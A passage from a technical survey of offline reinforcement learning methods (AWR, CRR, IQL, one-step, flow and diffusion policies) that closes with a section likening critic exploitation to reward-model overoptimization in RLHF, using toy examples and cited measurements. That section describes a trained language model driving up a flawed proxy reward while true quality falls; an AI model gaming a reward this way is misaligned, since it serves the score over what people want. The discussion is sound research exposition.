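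maximize E_{(s,a)∼D}[exp(A(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s)].

This is behavior cloning's likelihood loss with a weight on each record. Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *AWAC* that minimizing the divergence in the other direction, KL(π_θ‖π*), would require a cloned model of π_b to estimate the probability that π_b gives to each of the network's own actions.

In the gripper example, the advantage of lowering is 0.05, and that of closing the fingers early is −0.30. At β = 0.05, their weights are 2.7 and 0.0025. The demonstrators closed the fingers early one time in seven, but the ideal reweighted policy does so about once in 6,600 decisions.

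The objective omits the factor 1/Z(s), which would be hard to estimate from one action per state, so states where the choice of action matters get more weight. The average weight in the three-action state is 1.36 at β = 1 and about 7,300 at β = 0.1, compared with 1 in a state where all actions are equally good. Subtracting V(s) prevents a worse imbalance. Reward-weighted regression, an older method, bases the weights on the return itself. At β = 0.05, this would give a record near the end of a Can demonstration, with a return of 0.90, about six million times the weight of one at the start, with a return of 0.12. In their online tests, Peng and colleagues found that removing V(s) noticeably lowered performance.

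Very large weights can also make gradients explode, so Peng and colleagues cap each weight at 20. The cap affects how many records contribute meaningfully to training, which is commonly measured by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For the three equally common actions, this is 1.96 out of 3 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, nearly all the learning comes from one action, and the effective sample size is only 1.0001 without the cap and 1.10 with it.

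The cap also changes the method's target policy. Suppose demonstrators chose an action with an advantage of 1 once in a thousand times, and their other actions had advantages near 0. At β = 0.1, the uncapped weights would give this action a probability of 96%, which is close to the result of a pure support constraint. With the cap, its probability is 2%. Capped AWR therefore behaves more like a density constraint and gives little probability to very good actions that demonstrators almost never chose.

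### Returns and lucky outcomes

AWR's critic is a network that estimates only V(s). Peng and colleagues fit it to the returns in the data, with some bootstrapping from recorded states to reduce noise. The advantage of a recorded action is the return that followed it minus V(s). The critic therefore estimates the value of π_b and never evaluates an unrecorded action.

Peng and colleagues tested AWR offline on simulated robot tasks, using a million steps per task collected by policies trained with SAC. AWR matched or beat those policies and performed comparably to BCQ and BEAR.

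Judging an action by a single return is risky when outcomes are partly random. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, illustrate this with a choice between two levers. The first pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the records use the first lever. Return-weighted cloning makes the policy choose the first lever more often than the second at every β, because the first lever's lucky pulls have the highest returns. Lowering β to 0.05 makes the policy choose the first lever 88% of the time, compared with 67% in the data. With correct Q-values of 0.5 and 0.9, the policy would choose the second lever 99.9% of the time at the same β.

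### Critics that evaluate the current policy

AWAC (advantage-weighted actor critic) keeps AWR's actor update but takes the advantage from a learned Q-function. Its critic target is

y = r + γQ(s′,a′), with a′ drawn from the current policy.

AWAC's critic estimates the value of the current policy, which changes as the actor improves. Averaging over outcomes removes much of the effect of luck on these estimates, and bootstrapping lets the method combine parts of different demonstrations. Nair and colleagues designed AWAC mainly for policies that continue to train online after the offline phase.

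However, extrapolation error can return through a′, because the actor can produce unrecorded actions even though it trains only on recorded ones. In the obstacle example, a Gaussian policy puts much of its probability between the two routes, so the critic has to evaluate actions that no demonstrator took.

Critic-regularized regression (CRR), which Wang and colleagues developed at the same time, has an equivalent exponential version. It also has a binary version that copies an action only if its estimated advantage is positive. To estimate V(s), CRR averages the critic's values for several actions sampled from the actor. A stricter variant of the binary filter uses the highest of those values instead.

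The best filter depended on the task. On the simple task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the binary filter scored 860 and exponential weighting 664. On making a simulated humanoid run, exponential weighting scored 586, the binary filter 412, plain cloning 382 and the strict filter 226. The binary filter kept only 10 to 12% of the humanoid data and the strict one 2 to 5%, probably too little to learn such a complicated movement. All the CRR scores include an extra step at test time that samples several actions and favors those with high Q-values.

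Filtering works well only when the advantage estimates are accurate. Wang and colleagues observed that overestimated values made inferior recorded actions look better relative to the policy, so CRR tended to copy more of them as training continued. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (2021) found the opposite problem early in training, when binary filters rejected too much. It tested a filter that starts lenient and becomes stricter, but on its control tasks this only matched the standard filter's final performance. The critic's design mattered more in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), where CRR's performance dropped by 20.8% without a second critic and by 16.5% without layer normalization.

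### One-step methods

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, asked whether the critic needs to follow the improving policy at all. Their one-step method trains a critic with the target

y = r + γQ(s′,a′), where a′ is the action recorded at s′.

This critic estimates Q for the behavior policy π_b and is trained using only recorded actions. After it converges, the method improves the policy just once. It can do this with exponential advantage weights, with a KL penalty, or by choosing the highest-valued of several actions sampled from a cloned policy.

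Brandfonbrener and colleagues isolated the effect of repetition by running the same KL-penalized update as a one-step method and as an ordinary actor-critic loop. On Hopper data from a mediocre policy, one step scored 83.3 and the loop scored 54.2. The loop needed a stronger constraint to stay stable because the critic's errors built up from round to round. On HalfCheetah data from random actions, the loop scored 16.3 and one step scored 6.9. They conclude that repetition helps when the data are plentiful and varied, while one step is often preferable when the behavior policy is already good but has narrow coverage. Demonstrations by a skilled operator fit the second case.

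A critic for π_b can undervalue an action whose benefit depends on improving the actions that follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that the rim grasp leads to an awkward position where nine in ten recorded actions drop the can and one in ten, a particular turn of the wrist, has a value of 0.60. The middle grasp has a value of 0.25. The behavior critic values the rim grasp at only 0.06, so a one-step policy chooses the middle grasp, even though a policy that always followed the rim grasp with the wrist turn would get 0.60.

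### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, found a way to estimate the value of the best recorded choices without ever scoring an unrecorded action. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains V(s) on the errors u = Q(s,a) − V(s) for recorded actions, using the expectile loss

|τ − 1(u < 0)| u²,

where 1(u < 0) is 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, this is ordinary squared error up to a constant, and V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, positive errors count nine times as much as negative ones, which pushes V(s) upward. The solution at a given τ is called an expectile.

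In the awkward position after the rim grasp, V settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

τ × 0.1 × (0.60 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × V.

This gives V = 0.06 at τ = 0.5, 0.12 at 0.7, 0.30 at 0.9 and 0.55 at 0.99. At τ = 0.9, the rim grasp is worth more than the middle grasp. A larger τ loosens the constraint because it bases the value on rarer actions. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, V approaches the highest value of any action within the support of π_b as τ approaches 1. At the values of τ used in practice, an action's frequency still affects V. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes 0.7 as typical.

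IQL needs a separate network for V because applying the expectile loss directly to Bellman targets would overestimate actions that sometimes turn out well by chance. If one grasp leads to a value of 0.60 half the time and 0 otherwise, its true value is 0.30, but the 0.9 expectile of those outcomes is 0.54. IQL trains Q toward r + γV(s′) with squared error, which averages over outcomes, and applies the expectile loss only when fitting V, across actions. Averaging can't correct the value of a lucky grasp that appears only once in the dataset, because there are no other outcomes to average it with.

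IQL then extracts the policy with AWR's weighted cloning. Kostrikov and colleagues write the weight as exp(β(Q − V)), so a larger β loosens the constraint, the opposite of its effect in AWR. The policy does not influence the critic, so the policy's mistakes cannot enter the targets.

The four kinds of critic compare as follows:

| Method | Critic's target | What the critic estimates |
|---|---|---|
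| AWR | Recorded returns | Value of π_b |
| AWAC and CRR | r + γQ(s′,a′), with a′ from the current policy | Value of the current policy |
| One-step methods | r + γQ(s′,a′), with a′ from the data | Value of π_b |
| IQL | r + γV(s′), with V an upper expectile | Between the value of π_b and that of the best supported choices |

The difference shows up on AntMaze. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) reports scores for the four medium and large datasets, on which IQL averages 57.1 and the one-step method of Brandfonbrener and colleagues averages 0.1. However, the paper's own policy update averages 29.0 with a critic that also evaluates only π_b, so the choice of value target does not explain the whole gap.

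### Comparing ways to extract a policy

Park and colleagues tested how much the extraction step matters by training several policies from the same critic. They compared three methods:

- **AWR** clones recorded actions with exponential weights.
- **DDPG+BC** raises the critic's value of the policy's action and adds a cloning term, much as TD3+BC does.
- **Sampling** takes the highest-valued of several actions from a cloned policy.

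They combined these with critics from IQL, one-step learning and a contrastive method for tasks with variable goals. The study covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs, with separate variation in the amount of data for the critic and for the policy. They tuned each extraction method's strength for every combination. These scores average over all the dataset sizes:

| Environment and critic | AWR | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
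|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data, one-step | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large AntMaze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen, IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm with camera images, IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC did better than AWR or about as well in 15 of the 16 settings. That count includes one setting where every method scored zero and the Hopper result, where AWR was a point ahead. The largest gaps were on the exploratory datasets, which contain varied but mostly poor behavior. On Kitchen, which combines human demonstrations with data added by Park and colleagues, the gap was only four to six points.

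AWR's performance depended mainly on the amount of data for the policy, and more data for the critic often didn't help. DDPG+BC could benefit from more data for either one, depending on the strength of its constraint. On the exploratory walker data, AWR did poorly even when Park and colleagues made its constraint very loose, so the problem was not simply that the constraint was too tight.

They offer three explanations. The first is that AWR can only recombine recorded actions. With a Gaussian policy of fixed width, the mean it learns for a state is a weighted average of the actions recorded there, while DDPG+BC can follow the critic's gradient beyond them. Averaging is also a problem when demonstrators disagree, as in the obstacle example, where a third of them go left. If left (−1) is better than right (1) by 0.1, the records of going left get 79% of the weight at β = 0.05, and the mean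 is −0.57, which is between the two routes. A mixture of Gaussians, which CRR uses, can avoid this averaging, but it still cannot improve on the recorded actions by following the critic's gradient.

The second explanation is that AWR has a small effective sample. Without a cap on the weights, a record with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about 3,000 records with a weight of e². On the smallest dataset for one AntMaze task, AWR with a loose constraint overfitted severely, and its loss fell on the training data but rose on held-out data. DDPG+BC gives every recorded state equal weight.

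Third, exponential weights are always positive, so AWR trains the network to raise the probability of bad actions too, only less strongly. If every state in the dataset is unique, a flexible network can give each recorded action as much probability as possible, and the weights then make no difference to the optimum. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proved, for discrete actions and Gaussian policies, that AWR converges to plain cloning when each state has only one recorded action. In practice, weighting works to the extent that the network has to compromise between similar states. CRR's binary filter avoids this problem because it gives rejected actions a weight of zero.

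Kozakowski and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a game in which each action flips one of N bits and the goal is to turn zeros into ones. AWR began to deteriorate at N = 8, while their method still played well at N = 30. Their remedy is to weight several sampled actions in each state, which shifts probability from worse actions to better ones. Offline, they sampled from a Gaussian around each recorded action. This again requires a model, though a crude one, and a critic that can score unrecorded actions.

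### When weighting wins

Park and colleagues advise against ever using value-weighted cloning. Their own results contain one exception, the robot arm with camera images, where AWR outscored DDPG+BC by 23 to 20 with IQL's critic. With the contrastive critic, DDPG+BC scored higher, 16 to 13.

In the one-step experiments, Brandfonbrener and colleagues applied exponential weighting and a KL penalty to the same kind of critic and tuned each over six strengths. The penalty scored higher on ten of the twelve locomotion datasets, in one case by 83.3 to 56.7. Weighting scored higher on the other two, by 94.1 to 71.0 on Hopper data from the whole course of another agent's training and by 112.9 to 110.9 on Walker2d data from a mediocre policy and an expert. The KL penalty is not identical to DDPG+BC, but it also lets the actor follow the critic's gradient, and the overall pattern agrees with Park and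 colleagues' results.

Other results that appear to favor weighting are less relevant. CRR with exponential weights scored 586 on the humanoid running task, while a gradient method with the same type of critic scored 1. The gradient method had no behavior constraint, so the result shows the value of a constraint rather than of weighting. IQL's large lead over TD3+BC on AntMaze is also weak evidence for weighting, because the two methods train their critics differently and ReBRAC, which uses an actor penalty, later scored higher than IQL.

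Weighting still has practical advantages because it works with discrete actions and with critics that provide no useful gradient, and it needs the critic to be accurate only on recorded actions. This last advantage is especially important for IQL, whose critic trains only on those actions. DDPG+BC follows the critic's gradient toward other actions, where no training target has corrected its estimates. Errors there cannot spread through bootstrapping, but the actor can still exploit them. DDPG+BC is a sensible default when the actions are continuous and the data varied, but there is too little evidence to rule out weighting for a small set of demonstrations by skilled people.

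Researchers increasingly treat policy extraction as a separate choice from value learning. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) presents AWR and a policy gradient regularized by behavior cloning as alternative ways to extract a policy from the same IQL critic. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) leaves each base algorithm's value learning unchanged and studies only the actor's improvement step. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* keeps IQL's advantage estimates but uses them to guide a flow policy.

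### Learning from pairs of actions

A different approach starts from the same formula for π* but compares two actions in one state. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

β[log(π*(a₁|s)/π_b(a₁|s)) − log(π*(a₂|s)/π_b(a₂|s))] = A(s,a₁) − A(s,a₂).

The constant Z(s) cancels, so there is no need to estimate or drop it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on ranked pairs of responses, relies on the same cancellation. DPO learns which response people prefer but not by how much.

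Srinivasan and Knottenbelt's method, behavior preference regression (BPR), fits the size of the difference instead and needs no human rankings. It first trains a model π̂_b of the demonstrators, then minimizes the squared gap between

log π̂_b(a₁|s) − log π̂_b(a₂|s)

and

λ[(log π(a₁|s) − Q(s,a₁)) − (log π(a₂|s) − Q(s,a₂))].

The gap is zero for every pair when π is proportional to π̂_b^(1/λ) exp(Q). A larger λ loosens the constraint. At λ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, this policy is AWR's ideal policy with β = 1, and the three-action example again gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

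However, BPR reaches that policy with a method closer to BRAC's. It samples both actions from the current policy, so the critic must score unrecorded actions, and it needs the behavior model that AWR avoids. This model is energy-based, so it gives each action a score without computing a normalized probability. The score is enough here because the model's normalizing constant also cancels, but Srinivasan and Knottenbelt note that such models can be difficult to train and require a lot of computation.

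With one setting of λ throughout, BPR averaged 82.8 on six AntMaze datasets, compared with 63.0 for IQL and 76.9 for ReBRAC, which was tuned separately for each dataset. On nine locomotion datasets, BPR averaged 91.3, IQL 76.7 and ReBRAC 88.5. The scores for the other methods come from their original papers, so differences in critics and training may account for part of BPR's lead. On a humanoid that had to learn to walk from camera images, plain cloning beat BPR on all three datasets, though on one by only half a point.

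## Diffusion and flow models of the behavior policy

Most of the policies described so far have a single peak at one preferred action, perhaps with a Gaussian spread around it. As the obstacle example showed, they fit badly when people do the same task in different ways. Suppose now that half the demonstrators steer left (−0.8) and half steer right (0.8). A squared-error penalty then pulls the policy to 0, straight at the obstacle. A Gaussian clone has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, so only 12% of its samples land within 0.1 of either route.

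*Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) compared four methods on a task with two-dimensional actions. The dataset had 10,000 actions drawn from four tight clusters, each centered 0.8 from the origin, and one cluster had the highest average reward. TD3+BC failed to converge on that cluster because its cloning term pulled the policy toward the empty middle. BCQ mostly chose points between neighboring clusters because its autoencoder wrongly generated actions there, and BEAR's actions looked random. The diffusion policy found the best cluster.

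### From noise to an action

Diffusion and flow models both generate an action by starting from random numbers and correcting them in small steps. Flow models are simpler to describe. For a seven-number action in Can, sampling works like this:

1. Draw seven numbers z from a standard normal distribution and set x = z.
2. Give a network the state s, the current x and a time t that runs from 0 to 1. It returns a velocity v(t,s,x).
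3. Add v/M to x, advance t by 1/M, and repeat until t reaches 1. The final x is the action.

Training is a form of behavior cloning. For each recorded action a, draw some noise z and a random time t, take the point x = (1 − t)z + ta on the straight line between them, and minimize

‖v(t,s,x) − (a − z)‖².

The loss is still a squared error, so the network still averages, but only over the recorded actions that could have led to the current x. At t = 0 in the obstacle example, x is independent of the side, so the velocity points toward the middle. At t = 0.8, a point at x = 0.5 almost certainly lies on a line that ends at 0.8, so the velocity is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.2 = 1.5, toward the right-hand route. With a perfect network and small enough steps, positive noise ends at 0.8 and negative noise at −0.8.

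A diffusion model instead learns to predict the noise mixed into a recorded action during training. Its sampler removes the predicted noise in steps, usually adding a little fresh noise at each one. A flow's output, by contrast, depends only on the state and the initial z, and several of the methods below rely on this.

Diffusion and flow models, like other cloned policies, need a critic to improve on the demonstrators. Weighted cloning and picking the best of n sampled actions both work with these models, but neither uses the critic's gradient.

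### Backpropagating through the sampling steps

Wang, Hunt and Zhou's method, Diffusion Q-learning, adds the critic to the cloning loss. It minimizes

L_clone(θ) − αE[Q(s,a)],

where a is the action at the end of the sampling chain. As in TD3+BC, α is a constant η divided by the mean |Q|, and a larger η loosens the constraint.

Improving the policy requires passing the critic's gradient back through every sampling step, and each step multiplies the gradient by that step's derivative. Over ten steps, the gradient grows about 58-fold if each step multiplies it by 1.5, and shrinks to about a thousandth if each step halves it. In *Q-Flow*, Doo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) observed this effect on two-dimensional data arranged in spirals, where backpropagation through a flow reproduced the spirals well under a tight constraint but became unstable as they loosened the constraint.

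Wang, Hunt and Zhou used only five diffusion steps on D4RL, so training took about as long as CQL. With too few steps, the model fits the data less accurately. In their cluster experiment, a two-step version still placed some actions where there were no data.

They also swapped the diffusion model for an autoencoder on three locomotion datasets that mix mediocre and expert behavior:

| Use of the model | Autoencoder | Diffusion |
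|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 79.9 | 85.9 |
| BCQ's selection and small shifts | 105.1 | 106.0 |
| Training with the critic's gradient | 76.6 | 106.9 |

Replacing the autoencoder with the richer model made almost no difference within BCQ but a large difference when the critic could adjust the whole policy. However, two thirds of that large difference comes from Walker2d, where the autoencoder's results varied widely between runs.

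### Distilling a one-step policy

Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid the long chain by not steering the flow at all. Their method, FQL, trains a flow μ_θ(s,z) purely by cloning. A second network, μ_ω(s,z), turns noise into an action in one pass and minimizes

−Q(s, μ_ω(s,z)) + α‖μ_ω(s,z) − μ_θ(s,z)‖².

A larger α tightens the constraint. Because both networks receive the same z, the squared error does not pull the policy toward an average of different actions. In the obstacle example, the penalty holds the policy near 0.8 for positive noise and near −0.8 for negative noise. The penalty is an upper bound on the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which is closely related to the Wasserstein distance in the BRAC experiments.

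Computing each training target requires running the flow, which takes ten steps in the experiments. The finished policy needs only one pass to choose an action, so it is nearly as fast as a Gaussian policy.

The penalty's weakness is that it grows with distance. Suppose the critic rates left 0.1 above right and rises steadily from right to left, with no records in between to correct it. For positive noise, the best action is then 0.8 − 0.031/α. This is 0.77 at α = 1, so the policy stays on the worse side, and 0.02 at α = 0.04, where the obstacle is. The action reaches the left-hand route only at about α = 0.02, but negative noise then produces an action at the limit of −1. The KL penalty for always going left would be log 2, however far apart the routes were. Xia and Sun (2026), in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found both failures in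 a toy experiment with FQL, and they argue that this dependence on distance explains why the right α varies so much between tasks. Park, Li and Levine searched values from 3 to 1,000 on most tasks, and up to 30,000 on Adroit, where returns are much larger.

Distillation also loses detail. On the spiral data, FQL trained stably but could not reproduce the shape even under a tight constraint.

More recent work has made one-step policies faster to train and more effective. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning*, keep the policy near the flow with a single flow evaluation per update. Together with a simplified critic, this cut training time at least fivefold compared with earlier methods that model the distribution of returns. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*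 (2026) reports an average of 68 for its one-step policy on six OGBench tasks, against 47 for FQL.

### Searching the noise of a frozen model

A flow maps each noise z deterministically to an action, so a learner can keep the flow fixed and choose z. DSRL, the method of *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025), treats a frozen diffusion model as part of the environment. A small policy outputs the noise, and the frozen model turns it into an action. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the small policy, and training requires only forward passes through the diffusion model.

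Xia and Sun's method, FLP, adds an explicit constraint. Its policy draws z from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s), and it maximizes

E[Q(s,z)] − αKL(N(μ,σ²)‖N(0,I)),

where the divergence is simply ½Σ(σ² + μ² − 1 − log σ²). A larger α tightens the constraint. An ideal flow is invertible, so this number equals the KL divergence between the resulting actions and the clone's actions, which is normally hard to compute. In the obstacle example, μ = −1 and σ = 0.5 send the policy left 98% of the time at a divergence of 0.82. No intermediate action is needed to get there.

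Invertibility also saves computation. FLP runs the flow backward once to find the noise z that produces each recorded action, then trains the critic directly on pairs of states and noise. At run time, it scores four candidate values of z and decodes only the highest-scoring one.

On 50 OGBench tasks, FLP averaged 52.6 and FQL 43.8. The largest gain was in moving two cubes, where success rose from 29% to 69%. The same α worked well in nine of the ten environments. However, if the frozen flow model fits the demonstrators badly, the KL divergence measures distance from the wrong distribution, and no choice of noise can produce a movement the model never learned. The Gaussian over z also has only one peak, so it works poorly when several separate regions of noise have high critic values.

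DSRL also has practical problems. According to *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026), it needs an actor and 2 to 10 critics, requires tuning, and fails when applied directly to the larger action spaces of vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and written instructions. The paper instead proposes searching for one fixed noise vector and using it in every state.

### Penalizing the sampling path

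The critic rates finished actions, but a flow needs to know which way to move at every step. Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, supply these directions without backpropagating through the policy. Their method, QAM, starts from the objective

minimize E[∫₀¹ (2/σ_t²)‖f_θ − f_β‖² dt − τQ(s,a)].

Here f_θ is the policy's velocity, f_β is the frozen clone's velocity, and σ_t is the amount of noise the sampler adds at time t during training. The integral penalizes the policy for leaving the clone's path at any step, and a larger τ loosens the constraint. The optimal policy is proportional to π_b exp(τQ), which is AWR's formula with Q in place of the advantage and τ = 1/β.

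Minimizing this directly would bring the unstable gradients back. QAM instead propagates the critic's gradient at the finished action backward using the derivatives of the frozen clone. At each step, the result gives a correction to the clone's velocity, and the policy learns the corrected velocity by ordinary regression. Because the calculation doesn't use the policy's own derivatives, a badly behaved policy network cannot amplify the gradient.

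This approach requires a backward pass along every sampled path during training and a multi-step sampler at run time. *QAMM* (2026) trains a variant that predicts average velocities over longer intervals, so it needs fewer sampling steps to produce an action.

A shortcut would be to apply the critic to the half-formed action at each step. The critic has only ever trained on finished actions, though, and Doo and colleagues found its gradients unreliable on two of five test tasks. Their method, Q-Flow, trains an extra value function V(s,x,t) to predict the critic's score for the action that x will eventually become. The policy then learns the velocity

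(a − z) + (1/λ)∇ₓV(s,x,t),

so a larger λ tightens the constraint. With 50 flow steps, Q-Flow trains about twice as fast as backpropagation through the sampler. Its weak point is that V has to keep up with a flow that changes throughout training.

QAM has a different limitation, which it shares with every KL constraint. A good action can be too rare in the data for the policy to favor, even when it is very close to a common one. Suppose the right-hand records have a standard deviation of 0.05 around 0.8. An action of 1.0 then has about 1/3,000 of the density at the center. *Diffusion Policy Improvement with Proposal-Conditioned Refinement Flows* (Ha, Lee and Park, 2026) introduces PReFlow, which in effect blurs the clone before measuring the divergence. PReFlow picks the best of several proposals and adjusts it with a second flow, penalizing large adjustments. With a blur of standard deviation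 0.1, the action at 1.0 has about a fifth of the density at the center. This is a softer version of BCQ's bounded shift and has the same risk where the recorded actions fill only a thin band.

### Constraining whole sequences of actions

A model that matches demonstrators' single actions perfectly can still misrepresent their behavior. Suppose the arm is still far from the obstacle, and for five steps the state doesn't show which side the demonstrator has chosen. Each demonstrator picks a side and keeps to it. A clone that picks again at every step chooses the same side all five times in only one run out of 16. In the other runs, some of its movements cancel. The clone still matches π_b exactly at each step, so no constraint on single actions can detect the problem. It becomes detectable when the five actions are treated as a sequence, because the data contain only all-left and all-right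 sequences.

With action chunking, the policy chooses a sequence of actions as a unit, so the behavior constraint can apply to the whole sequence. Besides the best-of-n version described earlier, Li and colleagues tested a version that applies FQL's distillation to sequences, penalizing the policy's distance from the flow model's output. A sequence of five actions, each with seven numbers, contains 35 closely related numbers. A Gaussian with independent components represents these poorly, so a flow model is more useful with chunking than without it.

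Chunking therefore suits human data, but it slows the policy's reactions and makes the critic's task harder. In the Can task, a five-step sequence fixes the arm's actions for a quarter of a second. The distilled version solved 38% of Li and colleagues' OGBench trials after offline training, with averages ranging from 1% to 84% across task groups.

### A richer policy or a better critic

Published comparisons often change the policy and the critic together. Park, Li and Levine kept the critic's architecture and the code the same across four flow-based methods that differ only in how the policy uses the critic. Over 50 OGBench tasks, weighted cloning averaged 16.0, backpropagation through the flow 28.6, best of n 30.2 and FQL 43.8. ReBRAC, which has a single-peaked policy, averaged 31.0. Only FQL scored higher, so a flow policy was no advantage by itself.

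Doo and colleagues provide the other half of the comparison. They report results with a simple critic and with a stronger one, which uses a larger ensemble of networks and deliberately pessimistic estimates. Four groups of maze tasks appear in both sets. The manipulation tasks in the second set also use action chunks. Averaging their success rates gives:

| Method | Mazes, simple critic | Mazes, stronger critic | Manipulation, stronger critic |
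|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 32.8 | 57.8 | 26.7 |
| Backpropagation through a flow | 26.0 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| FQL | 37.5 | 37.5 | 34.0 |
| QAM | – | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| Q-Flow | 55.0 | 56.8 | 41.3 |

With the simple critic, Q-Flow, which has the richer policy, scored 22 points higher than ReBRAC in the mazes. The stronger critic raised ReBRAC's score by 25 points, eliminating that lead, while Q-Flow's score hardly improved. In manipulation, where the policies have to represent whole sequences, both QAM and Q-Flow stayed well ahead. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the policy and the critic, because the scores for the older methods come from two studies that tuned them independently. But it suggests that much of the apparent benefit of flow policies in the mazes comes from compensating for a weak critic.

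Replacing only the critic does not always help. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* combined its critic with FQL's policy training method, and the results were competitive but only sometimes better.

With the simple critic, Q-Flow averages 54.4 over all 50 tasks, well below ReBRAC-v2's 74.8. Ha and colleagues describe PReFlow's offline scores only as competitive. PReFlow's clearest success came after 500,000 further steps of online training, when it reached 91%, the highest score among the methods they compared.

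Demonstrators' disagreements may also matter less in practice than the obstacle example implies. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared generative policies with plain regression for imitating robot demonstrations. The generative policies did better only on tasks that demand high precision, such as Tool Hang and Transport, and the actions showed no distinct modes even in symmetric, ambiguous states. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the demonstrations are few relative to the number of values in each observation, so the network rarely receives conflicting actions for effectively the same input.

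Results on the human demonstrations of pen twirling support the same conclusion. In Park, Li and Levine's comparison, ReBRAC scored 103, behavior cloning with a Gaussian policy scored 71, and FQL scored 53. The later one-step method that beat FQL on OGBench scored 82. With so few demonstrations, a flow model has little variety to capture and can easily overfit.

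## Exploiting a learned critic compared with overoptimizing a reward model

An actor that maximizes a flawed critic is one case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The training of language models provides another case, and researchers have measured it more carefully. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps:

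1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate good example responses, often written by people. This is behavior cloning, and it produces the reference model.
2. Show people pairs of responses to the same prompt and train a reward model r to predict which one they prefer. The usual formula gives the probability that they prefer y₁ to y₂ as 1/(1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))).
3. Train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high r, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the reference model.

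Each part has a counterpart in offline reinforcement learning:

| Offline reinforcement learning | RLHF |
|---|---|
| State and action | Prompt and response |
| Critic Q(s,a) | Reward model r |
| Behavior policy π_b | Reference model |
| Action missing from the data | Odd response, unlike those people compared |
| True return | What people actually want |

In both settings, training can reach a point of overoptimization, where the learned score keeps rising while the true objective falls.

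### A proxy that first helps and then hurts

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a model can produce three responses, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reference model π₀ produces them with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The reward model mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature, on which the rare third response scores highest. It assigns them rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response gets the highest reward.

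Training with a KL penalty of weight β leads to the policy

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

which is AWR's formula with the reward in place of the advantage. A larger β tightens the constraint. Gans gives the true quality at the two ends of the path, and the formula supplies the rest:

| β | Probability of the worst response | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
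| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Limit at 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

At first, optimization mainly moves probability from the second response to the first, because the reward model scores the first 0.14 higher. Once the second response has almost no probability left, the only reward left to gain comes from the mistaken 0.02 difference between the reward model's scores for the first and third responses. As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, but true quality peaks near β = 0.035, and below about β = 0.008 the policy is worse than the reference model.

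Picking the best of n samples has the same effect. Average quality falls from 0.844 at n = 4 to 0.808 at n = 10 and 0.466 at n = 100.

Checking the reward model on ordinary responses would not reveal the problem, because its rewards have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality over samples from the reference model. A critic can likewise be accurate on recorded actions and still lead the actor to a bad action.

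True quality may never rise during optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a toy problem where the base policy's true reward is about 0.31. The first proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at the start, and the true reward rises to about 0.67 before it falls. The second is badly wrong about outputs the base policy can easily reach, so the true reward falls from the start. Even a policy family with a limited range of movement ends with a true reward of 0.04 and a proxy reward of 0.87. A constraint toward the base policy helps only if the proxy is reasonably accurate near that policy.

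### The measured curves

Measuring overoptimization in real language models requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and human judgments are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs. Finally, they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its responses.

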